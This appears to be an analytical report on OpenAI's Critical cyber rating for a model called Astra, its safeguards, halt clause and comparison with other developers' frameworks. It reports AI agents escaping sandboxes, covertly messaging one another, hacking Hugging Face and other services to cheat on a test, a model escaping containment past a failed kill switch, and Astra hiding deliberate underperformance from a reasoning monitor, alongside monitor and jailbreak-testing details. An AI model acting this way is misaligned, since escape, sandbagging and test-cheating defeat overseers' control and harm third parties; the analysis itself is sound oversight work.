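Failures like these are also becoming harder to interpret, because Astra can hide deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed against Irregular's targets, but it does mean that testers should give more weight to its successes than to its failures.

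### OpenAI's case for an overall judgement

OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions for Critical it thought Astra had met. After describing the benchmarks and the supervised attacks, it wrote that "all together" its investigation had led it to conclude that Astra met the threshold. Its plain-language summary follows the first condition. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, described the finding to reporters in almost the same words, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

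There are decent reasons to judge the evidence as a whole. In its framework, OpenAI treats tests as signs that a model "may" have reached a threshold, and leaves the conclusion to people. When it released Sol, OpenAI argued that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. Astra's tests also give a much better picture together than any of them does alone, because each covers only part of an attack. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, SRE-Bench ends before the break-in, and the supervised attacks cover few products.

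Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the judgement, because OpenAI gives no pass mark for any of the six cyber tests. It may have set some privately, since its framework calls for them. Without published marks, a reader can't tell whether Astra only just met the threshold or far exceeded it, or what result would have kept it at High. In the biology part of the same system card, where Astra stayed at High, OpenAI does give a pass mark for each of its four tests for Critical. Those marks are preliminary, and OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on most of them, but they let a reader see how far Astra fell short.

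### The exploit condition

Astra clearly meets some of the terms of the first condition, which covers zero-day exploits. Its exploits worked, used flaws that nobody had reported, and ranged in severity from tampering with text messages to taking full control of an operating system.

The "without human intervention" criterion is nearly as clear. The experts told Astra to adapt its browser attack after they noticed that the first copy of the browser lacked some protections. An attacker's model would have had to discover this itself, or its attack would have failed against the real product. But the experts only corrected the target and didn't help with the attack, which is closer to setting a new task than to helping with the old one.

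The dispute is over the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems". One browser and one operating system are only two products, which is not "many" in ordinary English. There are three ways to reach a larger number, but each has a problem.

One way to interpret "many" is to count the machines that run the two products. This fits OpenAI's concern with severe harm, but one exploit for one popular product would then be enough, and "many" would add almost nothing to the definition.

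Another way to reach "many" systems is to add the other products that Astra broke into. The 10 Sandbox Bench targets, the database, the phone and V8 bring the total to more than a dozen. Most of these were real products with zero-days, but they were less well protected. OpenAI describes the Sandbox Bench targets as a first layer of defence, and Irregular says none of its own successes was against a fully hardened target. Including these products therefore requires a looser definition of "hardened".

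The third way is to treat the two products as a sample. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in wide use, so a model that can break one of each in under two days could probably break many others if someone paid for the attempts. This is the most convincing argument, and probably the one OpenAI had in mind, since the condition is about what a model *can* do. But we don't know how many products Astra failed to break. The inference is strong if OpenAI tried only two products and Astra broke both, but much weaker if OpenAI tried many and reported the best two.

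It is also doubtful whether the evidence covers "critical systems". OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. None of the targets that OpenAI or Irregular has described is a power station's control system or a bank's network. Power stations and banks do run browsers, databases and operating systems, so the results are relevant to them, but an attacker who has compromised a browser still needs many more steps to disable a power station.

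On the public evidence, Astra probably meets the exploit condition, but OpenAI has not shown this conclusively, because it has to infer from two products what Astra could do to many others. OpenAI may have evidence to support the finding and be withholding it until the products' makers have fixed the flaws.

### The attack condition

The second condition, about new strategies for complete attacks, might look like the easier one to meet, because it doesn't require "many" targets.

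OpenAI also defines novelty broadly. Its framework gives attacks that use "novel zero-days" as an example of a novel operation. The browser attack was new by that standard, and Astra worked out how to do it from a general goal. Astra meets this condition too if a browser in a laboratory counts as a target and breaking out of it counts as a complete attack.

That reading stretches the meaning of "end-to-end". A real attacker has to choose a victim, get the malicious file to them, move through the network, avoid the security team and then steal or destroy something. OpenAI's experts tested one part of this, which is usually the hardest. CyScenarioBench tests whole operations, and Astra's score of 59% shows that it can often complete them. But Irregular reported no success against fully hardened targets in any of its tests, and the evasion scores barely changed. The British government's tests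 of Astra are also relevant to this condition, but OpenAI did not cite them as grounds for the rating.

The evidence that Astra meets the attack condition therefore looks weaker than the evidence that it meets the exploit condition. A model has to meet at least one of them in full to be rated Critical, so partial success on both is not enough. If the rating is correct under the framework's wording, it is most likely because Astra meets the exploit condition.

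### Premature or overdue

No prominent researcher appears to have publicly argued that the September rating came too early. A critic could cite Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets and the small number of products in OpenAI's own trials. They could add that a Critical rating is good advertising because it signals to buyers that the model is extremely capable. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Astra shipped "minus the part that had earned it the rating". OpenAI could therefore promote a dangerous ability that ordinary customers would not get.

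Advertising is a weak explanation for the rating. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It could have advertised the same benchmark scores with a High rating and avoided some of the delays and interruptions.

The opposite complaint, that OpenAI should have declared a model Critical sooner, has named supporters and better evidence. It began with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. During a cyber test, Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three previously unknown flaws that the models had used. It found the models' ability unsurprising, because benchmarks and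 expert assessments had already indicated it.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that three people who work on AI policy and oversight were questioning the High rating within days. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully" like it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition put the models over the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

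Johnson also saw how OpenAI might defend itself. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. He suggested that OpenAI might want to see a more severe exploit, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. Astra produced that kind of exploit in the supervised trials a few weeks later. His example makes the September rating easier to defend and gives OpenAI a reason for not having applied it in July.

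That defence works only for the exploit condition. The attack condition doesn't mention severity or "many" systems, and the July incident fits it rather well. The models planned and carried out a complete attack on a real company, using new zero-days, without being told to. OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The main doubt is whether Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's test environment count as hardened. OpenAI had built the environment to keep its models off the internet, and it has since strengthened the isolation, which suggests the original defences were not good enough.

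OpenAI has mainly responded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and that the models were running with some of those safeguards reduced. This is relevant to the risk for customers, but it doesn't answer Calvin's question about the rating, because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do without safeguards.

The stronger of the two models is harder to classify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal research model, comparable in scale to Sol, was mainly responsible for the incident. Fortune reports that OpenAI has since deactivated that model, and describes Astra as the first model OpenAI *plans to release* that meets the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed previous models, "including" Sol, as High, but did not name the research model. When Fortune asked in July whether the models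 in the incident had met the standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report.

The critics were probably right that the rating was overdue, at least for the research model. OpenAI's main test for ruling out Critical, VulnLMP, measured whether a model could develop exploits against hardened software, not whether it could carry out a complete attack on an organisation. A model could fail that test and still break into an organisation, as the models did at Hugging Face. Although Astra was not involved, that break-in is better public evidence for the attack condition than anything in Astra's system card.

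## What the Critical rating changed in training, release and access

OpenAI paused some of Astra's training in July 2026, before it suspected that the model might be Critical. It did so in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI has often described its responses to the break-in and the rating together, which can make the rating seem to have changed more than it did. The broadest pauses in training followed security incidents. The rating led to tighter rules for work on Astra, and to a release that gives vetted users access to much more of the model's hacking ability than other users get.

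### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software. Many copies of the models ran at once as agents, in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. The agents found flaws in the server and used them to get online. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had given them separate tasks.

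Agents that were stuck began looking for answers in other companies' systems. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them, along with previously unknown flaws, to take control of some of Hugging Face's servers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. In the same month, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

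The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the flag they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because, as their reasoning showed, they expected the grader to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the continued attacks did not affect their scores.

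OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the messages and the forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package server, and the security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the messages. OpenAI did not begin a proper investigation until after an alert on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

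During these tests, OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the break-in to improve its monitoring, so catching the same incident in hindsight is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different one.

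### Separating the incident from the rating

OpenAI first paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates this second pause to July. OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, so the rating cannot have caused the July pause.

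The measures OpenAI announced on 7 August resulted from the rating. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and strengthened protection of the model's files. It also began preparing security advice for the outside firms that would test the model. Some later measures resulted only partly from the rating.

| Measure | What prompted it |
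|---|---|
| Pause in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as Sol or more so | Hugging Face |
| Stricter isolation of research systems | Both |
| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | Both |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Rating |
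| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | Rating |
| Encryption of Astra's files and tighter access to them | Rating |
| Alignment tests that Astra models must pass before internal use | Rating |

The isolation rules address the weakness the agents exploited. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code and separates risky work from the internet, so that compromising one system should not be enough to escape. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and uses its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks.

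Encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that OpenAI saves during training, prevents a thief from running a stolen copy without the key. OpenAI also limited Astra's use inside the company at first, then let more staff use it as a coding agent.

Of the measures for which OpenAI has given a figure, monitoring uses the most computing. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing being monitored, or roughly 20 hours for every 100 the model uses. The estimate applies only to monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing, and the percentage varies a lot between kinds of work.

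OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to stop the work if they can't. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the finding. That is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack, but it would be too long if a model already had a working exploit.

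OpenAI restarted the largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It announced the Critical rating on 1 September. The confirmed rating therefore did not stop the run. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold that day.

According to Axios, OpenAI stressed in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The measures specific to Astra support this claim. But OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the rating, because following a policy written in advance looks better than responding to an accident.

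Anthropic is a useful comparison because its main safety policy has no cyber threshold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused work in some training environments after its own incidents, to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. These incidents led to much the same response as OpenAI's without any rating, which makes it more likely that OpenAI would have made many of its changes even if Astra had stayed at High.

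### The second pause

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. According to the Los Angeles Times, agents found and used developer keys for a Department of Education data service, though they collected only public information. Other agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being instructed to. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

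The more serious reason for the pause seems to have been another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. A kill switch also failed. The escape happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. It is good evidence that the isolation OpenAI had spent August strengthening still had gaps, although the model that escaped may not have been an Astra model.

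OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that training resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet.

Neither pause in training stopped OpenAI from releasing products. On 29 September, four days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Pausing training while continuing to release products is consistent if the danger lies mainly in training environments with weaker safeguards than the public product. However, the pauses covered much less than all of the company's work on powerful agents.

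### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the model's rating. The Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient. The safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and attacks that the model might start by itself.

OpenAI relies first on refusals to stop malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with AI attackers told to jailbreak its earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which supports the result.

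A 91.5% refusal rate would be inadequate as the only barrier, because an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer in eight independent attempts. However, these prompts were unusually hard to resist.

If the model starts to answer a dangerous request, detectors that monitor its internal activity can pause the reply while another system checks it. Other classifiers scan the conversation and pass anything related to cyberattacks to a specialised model, which can block the answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep making dangerous requests, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

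Tests of the whole system were more encouraging than the refusal rate. Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company says it has addressed them. These attackers had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which outsiders don't have. One part of this testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist and aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find.

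To test for unprompted attacks, OpenAI built imitations of the Hugging Face incident. In one, it gave models very hard exploit tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding system. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to break into that target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another, models could discover a message board where other agents appeared to be cooperating. In runs where the model found the board, Sol took an unauthorised action 52% of the time and Astra never did, though Astra tried to communicate with the other agents in 27% of its runs.

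These are large improvements on the behaviour that OpenAI had most reason to fix, but they are weaker evidence about how the model behaves in situations the company did not think to simulate. Six days after release, OpenAI updated the system card to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

OpenAI also monitors customers' agents for unauthorised actions. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the customer may be able to review it and continue. For developers who connect their own software to Astra, the task simply stops. The monitor can halt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI said before the launch that it expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

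The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may do damage before the monitor reacts. For requests from developers' software that carry no lasting record of the conversation, OpenAI can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the agent. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, which weakens any monitor that relies on it.

Two cheaper models help show how much of this comes from the Critical tier. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, treated both as High, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Both resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so better refusals aren't unique to a Critical model. Monitoring customers' agents for misaligned behaviour is a clearer difference, since OpenAI introduced it for Astra.

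### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Astra's default refusals also hinder people who defend software. OpenAI addresses this with Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for vetted users that it also calls Daybreak access. The scheme predates the Critical rating. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* described the company's plans to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

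Access now has two main levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer cyber filters, for work such as finding flaws, studying malicious software and checking fixes, though Sol itself could still refuse requests. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained for more advanced work, including developing exploits.

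OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* illustrates the difference with a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's protections to read a browser's cookies. Sol refused under Daybreak Blue, but GPT-5.6-Cyber helped under Daybreak Red. A penetration tester may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it.

Astra's cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often the models completed various kinds of security work:

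| Task | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Under 100% | 100% | Under 100% | 100% |
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for authorised testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These rates measure willingness as well as skill. By default, Astra wrote fewer exploits than Sol, although it is much better at exploitation.

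Blue still has limits. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests, though many of the requests fall outside Blue's purpose. The first organisations to receive Astra through Daybreak also had to work under Astra's full production safeguards, so the rates in the table may overstate what they could do at launch.

A jump from 2.4% to 92% makes vetting very important. OpenAI relies on the model and its filters to prevent harm by ordinary customers, but with Blue users it relies much more on having chosen honest people and on nobody stealing their accounts. Individual members who don't switch on extra account security get only standard access, and OpenAI is also restricting access in high-risk countries. These precautions make sense, but they do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so OpenAI keeps monitoring Daybreak users.

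### GPT-6 Cyber, the second Critical model

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber had been rated High. Only selected Daybreak Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber at first, and all approved Red customers were due to get it over the following weeks. Also on 5 November, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer.

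Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical but have very different terms of release. Anyone with a suitable ChatGPT plan can use Astra, because OpenAI trained it to refuse most dangerous requests. Similar refusals would defeat the purpose of GPT-6 Cyber, so its safety depends mainly on limiting who can use it.

The Insider, citing The Verge, reports that the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests how well models turn known flaws into exploits. Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its task less than 1% of the time, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. According to The Insider, OpenAI remains concerned that a model may recognise such a test and behave differently.

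OpenAI also reported results on real software. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI said it had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

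The Firefox result is easier to trust than the Linux one because Mozilla judged the severity itself and has begun releasing fixes. The Linux numbers are larger, but they come from OpenAI, and exploiting a kernel flaw may require unusual settings or access that an attacker wouldn't have. They also don't settle the dispute over "many" systems, since Linux is one product. OpenAI's researchers worked with the model, so these findings aren't a clean test of what it can do "without human intervention".

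As with Mythos Preview, the more urgent question for defenders is how fast the maintainers can deal with the reports. Proposed fixes should help, but someone still has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else.

### Whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt clause

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although its framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified Critical-level standards. Whether OpenAI broke this rule depends on when the rule took effect and whether the standards existed by then.

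The most favourable date for OpenAI is 1 September, when it announced that Astra had met the threshold. It had put new requirements in place for its largest run by 28 August, so it could say that there was nothing left to halt. But if the clause applies only from the announcement, a company could avoid it for weeks by being slow to confirm a rating.

There is a better case that the duty began on 7 August. Under OpenAI's framework, models "forecasted to reach" Critical also need extra safeguards during development. OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical, which is a little weaker than forecasting it, but it acted as though the duty had begun. According to Axios, OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, though the framework uses the word "halt".

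The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI had specified the standards by 7 August. That day it listed stricter controls and paused work on Astra that did not meet them, which suggests that it had at least an outline. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the incident and had only "started implementing" them. By then some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI may therefore have let some of Astra's development continue while it was still writing the standards, which the clause forbids if read strictly.

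A partial pause was still more sensible than a literal halt because it let OpenAI prioritize moving safety and alignment work to the new environments. OpenAI deserves more criticism for leaving a badly written clause unchanged until it mattered.

The Critical standards are harder to find. OpenAI's posts of August and September describe types of control and, in a few cases, a target such as the 30-minute alert. They don't specify what kind of attack the isolation must withstand or how often a monitor may miss something. The Preparedness Framework's appendix gives examples only for High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on legal compliance, defers to the Preparedness Framework on the most serious risks, so the Preparedness Framework is the obvious place for a Critical standard.

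The standards may be in an internal document. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on a Safeguards Report and published only a summary, partly because the full text could help attackers. That risk justifies withholding details of a particular defence, but not the level of protection required, which OpenAI could state without revealing how the defences achieve it.

Judging by the public record, OpenAI probably met the wording of the clause by 28 August, but it is doubtful that it did so in the three weeks before. Meeting the wording is weak reassurance, since a model escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had set its new requirements.

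Critics have mostly addressed the pace of development rather than the wording of the clause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying or limiting some work but that neither was stopping, and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". Altman justified OpenAI's slowdown by saying that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which is a reason for caution with any capable model, whatever its cyber rating.

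OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay on 6 September that AI companies could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer because they had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments that are now voluntary, Mink reported in The Rundown, a technology newsletter. The essay did not say what level of risk should trigger a pause or how long one should last. OpenAI's halt clause has a trigger but no outside enforcement. Pachocki's proposal would add that enforcement but leave adequate safeguards undefined.

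In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI does not quote the halt clause or explain how the company satisfied it. It responds to the criticism more generally, saying that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused work that fell short of its new controls, and released the model only once it believed the safeguards were sufficient. Even if all of this is true, it does not settle whether development should have stopped completely on 7 August.

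The promised rewrite of the framework could resolve this for future models. OpenAI said in August that the new version would combine its safeguards for training and release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. Meanwhile, it has released two Critical models under the current framework, which requires it to specify a Critical standard but doesn't contain one.

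### How well the laboratories protect their models

Refusals, monitors and account bans do not protect against someone who steals Astra's files, so securing those files matters more for a Critical model than for a weaker one.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, while levels 4 and 5 are for defence against capable states. According to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah, the Financial Times report cited two people familiar with the matter and described security assessments that warned of significant risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers.

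Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. If the report is accurate, it casts serious doubt on OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company, and state hackers are the outsiders most likely to want a model like Astra. Encryption makes a stored copy of the model harder to steal, but the computers that run the model need the key, so an intruder who took over those computers might still get it.

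The reported security level is also about the same for both companies, so OpenAI's Critical rating does not seem to have put its overall security clearly ahead. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems so that they could assess safety measures as well as abilities. Such access would let outsiders check whether OpenAI has a Critical standard and meets it.

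## Cyber thresholds at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and other developers

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests how well models turn known flaws into working exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, the two models that OpenAI has rated Critical, scored lower. Carbon has no Critical rating because Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, doesn't use OpenAI's tiers. It uses its own "critical capability level", which depends on how much harm a model could add. Other developers use "critical" in other ways or have no cyber tier.

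### Google DeepMind's single level

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical capability level for cyber. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". *Uplift* is the help a model gives beyond what attackers could manage without generative AI. *Expected harm* is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability, so a model that raised the yearly chance of a nationwide hospital shutdown from 1% to 3% would add 2% of the shutdown's damage to yearly expected harm. Google gives no figure for "severe" or "sufficient".

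This definition doesn't mention zero-days, hardened targets or working without human help, which are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical. A model could therefore reach Google's level by helping criminals with modest skills attack thousands of poorly defended hospitals. Google might also decide that a model that writes very good exploits falls short of the level, if it expects defenders to fix the flaws in time.

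Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how its staff judged uplift. They studied past high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how far AI could reduce it. Suppose an attack on a hospital costs $1 million, with $600,000 spent on finding flaws and writing exploits and $400,000 on everything else. A model that cut the first part by 90% would reduce the total to $460,000. Even if a model eliminated the first part, the attack would still cost $400,000, so a perfect score on an exploit benchmark doesn't establish whether a model has reached Google's threshold.

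Google also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below the critical level, meant to identify models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, consults internal and external experts, and draws up a response plan. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan can consist of moving the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original test was too easy, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by making later alerts less likely.

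Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for significant harm that falls short of severe. Google has set them for biological and some other risks, but not for cyber.

Once a model reaches the cyber level, Google must write a safety case before releasing it outside the company. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google doesn't need one to use the model internally or develop it further. OpenAI, by contrast, requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

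Google also recommends a security standard that it calls Level 2+, which adds protection against dishonest insiders and well-resourced criminals to level 2 on RAND's scale. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defence could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The standard isn't binding, because Google can judge its existing security adequate, for instance by comparing it with other companies' security for similar models.

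Google leaves the release decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security standard but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is fair. OpenAI gives its leadership very wide discretion, but outsiders at least know who makes the decision.

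### How Google classed its Gemini models

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had received the same classification.

Google was less sure about Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. The main cyber finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level.

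Google does not say in that sentence that Argon has reached the level, or even confirm that it is approaching it. On a literal reading, Argon belongs near the alert threshold, and Google had no duty to write a safety case. But Google also reported a significant step up in ability and said it had added safeguards in response. OpenAI had been similarly unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex but treated it as High, so outsiders could hold the company to that tier.

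Zvi found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without the context needed to interpret them, and called its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". Zvi also noted that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. Zvi thinks this works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only wants to look safe.

Google first gave Argon to approved defenders in its Fairwind Program, while taking part in the US government's voluntary testing process. These defenders and Google's own teams received a version without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and other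 frontier models had missed it. Google released Argon to businesses and consumers about two weeks after announcing it.

Carbon followed at the end of October, again starting with selected defenders. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* compares it with Astra on three tests:

| Test | What the model does | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finds flaws in browser engines | 88.2% | 85.4% |
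| ExploitGym | Turns known flaws into exploits | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| CWE-bench | Repairs flaws | 71% | 68% |

The gap on ExploitGym is large enough to take seriously. The SEC-bench Pro scores are close, and OpenAI had changed that test's grader, so the difference may not mean much. Scores can also depend on guardrails, tools and token budget, and Google ran Carbon without guardrails.

These scores make it hard to assume that Carbon is less dangerous than Astra just because only Astra is rated Critical. They don't show that Carbon would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, because ExploitGym doesn't test whether a model can find flaws itself, as Astra had to in OpenAI's supervised attacks. Google does not appear to have said publicly whether Carbon reached the company's own critical level.

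### Other developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework treating advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks share an outline but differ on what their cyber thresholds measure.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes, including the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch it. Meta rates a model critical if it would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release. It rates a model high if the model gives significant help without making the scenario possible. Meta's critical level therefore takes safeguards into account,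 as OpenAI's grades did in 2023, but OpenAI's current critical level does not.

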